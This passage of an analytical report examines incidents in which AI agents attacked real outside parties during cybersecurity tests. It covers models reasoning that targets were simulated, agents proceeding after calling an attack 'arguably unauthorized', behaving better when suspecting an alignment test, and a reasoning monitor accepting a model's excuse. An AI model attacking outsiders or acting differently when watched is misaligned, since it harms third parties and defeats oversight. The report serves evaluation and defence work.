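Models often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was fictional. The most common, in 90% of answers, was that the project contained a settings file for an AI coding tool, which many human programmers have. Another was that the date was 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid reason, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and they take this as a sign of "motivated reasoning" towards finishing the task. This pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer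 was real and models that concluded so had little need for invalid reasons when plenty of valid ones were available.

Anthropic ran a more persuasive experiment, in which it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same results that the model had seen during the package incident, but without the history of the task. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Since the model and the evidence were the same, the difference must have come from the task and its history. Mythos 5 had also noted several times that its next step would work whether the environment was real or not.

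Anthropic has since withdrawn its July explanation and says it should not have relied on the models' own statements about what they believed. It now says the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and were reckless about harm. The two sets of experiments do not fully agree, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5 stopped when the evidence was unambiguous. Sixteen remarks in a long summary may have left more room for doubt than Anthropic's evidence did. The research model may have stopped by chance, because it usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran it from earlier points.

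Belief that the target was fictional explains even less about the remaining incidents. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed, without checking, that it had permission to attack. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it lacked permission. OpenAI's agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was a third party and that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", then proceeded. A mistaken belief therefore probably contributed in some runs but cannot be the general cause. Even a sincere mistaken belief did not protect the security company whose database Mythos 5 entered. A boundary that protects outsiders only when the model recognises them as real depends on the model's judgement, which failed in these incidents.

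### What the lower rates of newer models show

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios in which an agent stuck on a cybersecurity challenge could attack an unrelated software project. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
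| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5, and when they held back, they mostly gave the right reason, that the attack was harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 also scored zero, but mainly because it met or expected practical obstacles. OpenAI's more capable models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, scored 7% and 32%, so a zero from a model that could not manage the attack is weak evidence of how its successor will behave.

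The figures also depend heavily on the scenario. In Anthropic's own re-creation of the package incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved harmfully about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The other study also found an improvement, but its rate for the same two models was 1% or less, so an operator could not honestly quote either figure as the rate for its own agent.

A more awkward limit is that the newer Anthropic models suspected a test of their alignment (whether they act as intended) much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects such a test may behave differently when it doesn't. The measured attack rate averages runs with and without this suspicion, so it can hide how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

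Suppose a model is suspicious in 95% of 300 runs and never attacks in those. Only the other 15 runs provide useful evidence. One attack among them would be a rate of 0.3% overall but about 7% of the unsuspecting runs. If there were no attacks at all, 300 informative runs would rule out a rate above about 1%, but 15 would rule out only rates above about 18%. Reading the model's reasoning may not reveal every suspicious run, because a model can be suspicious without writing it down.

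None of this proves that the newer models are unsafe. In a separate evaluation, Anthropic found a lower level of biased reasoning in them, and found that more alignment training reduced it. Some of the improvement may well be real, but Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell how much.

A model that suspects its surroundings are fake might also attack more freely because it thinks nobody is there, which can distort the result in the other direction. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, which was true, so its 32% result may overstate what it would do to real people. Operators still can't dismiss such results entirely, because models sometimes reason that they are in a simulation when the work is real. OpenAI has reported this in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic.

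### What the organisations changed

AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for a test instead of allowing it by default. It is adding finer network controls, monitors that can block an action as it happens, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that AISI had also scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour. Anthropic has set requirements for outside partners to meet before they run unreleased models without safeguards, and its pre-release tests now include a challenge that cannot be solved within scope. OpenAI quarantined the research model that drove the Hugging Face incident. It is also building more isolated sandboxes, restricting internet access and centralising its response to incidents, so that a warning seen by one team is more likely to reach others.

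Both companies are investing in monitors that read a model's reasoning, but Anthropic's results show a risk in relying on them. Anthropic tested its new reasoning monitors, which review transcripts afterwards, on its first three incidents. They missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which block actions, reliably caught the behaviour. However, Anthropic already understood these incidents, and the next one may look different.

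The network changes deserve the most weight because they protect outsiders whatever the model believes. AISI (2026) now states that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Testers could, for example, copy the software that agents may need onto a server with no outside connection, unlike OpenAI's package server. Agents would then lack any tool that wasn't copied, so the test might underestimate a real attacker. That limitation seems acceptable for most tests. If a measurement depends on the internet, testers could build imitation websites and accounts or ask the owners of real ones for permission.

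The company with the invoice agent faces the same choice when it hires people to attack a test copy. If that copy has a working email account, a successful attack could send a real customer a false accusation against a real supplier. The copy should be able to email only addresses that belong to the company, and somebody should check this before the first attack by trying to send a message to an outside address.
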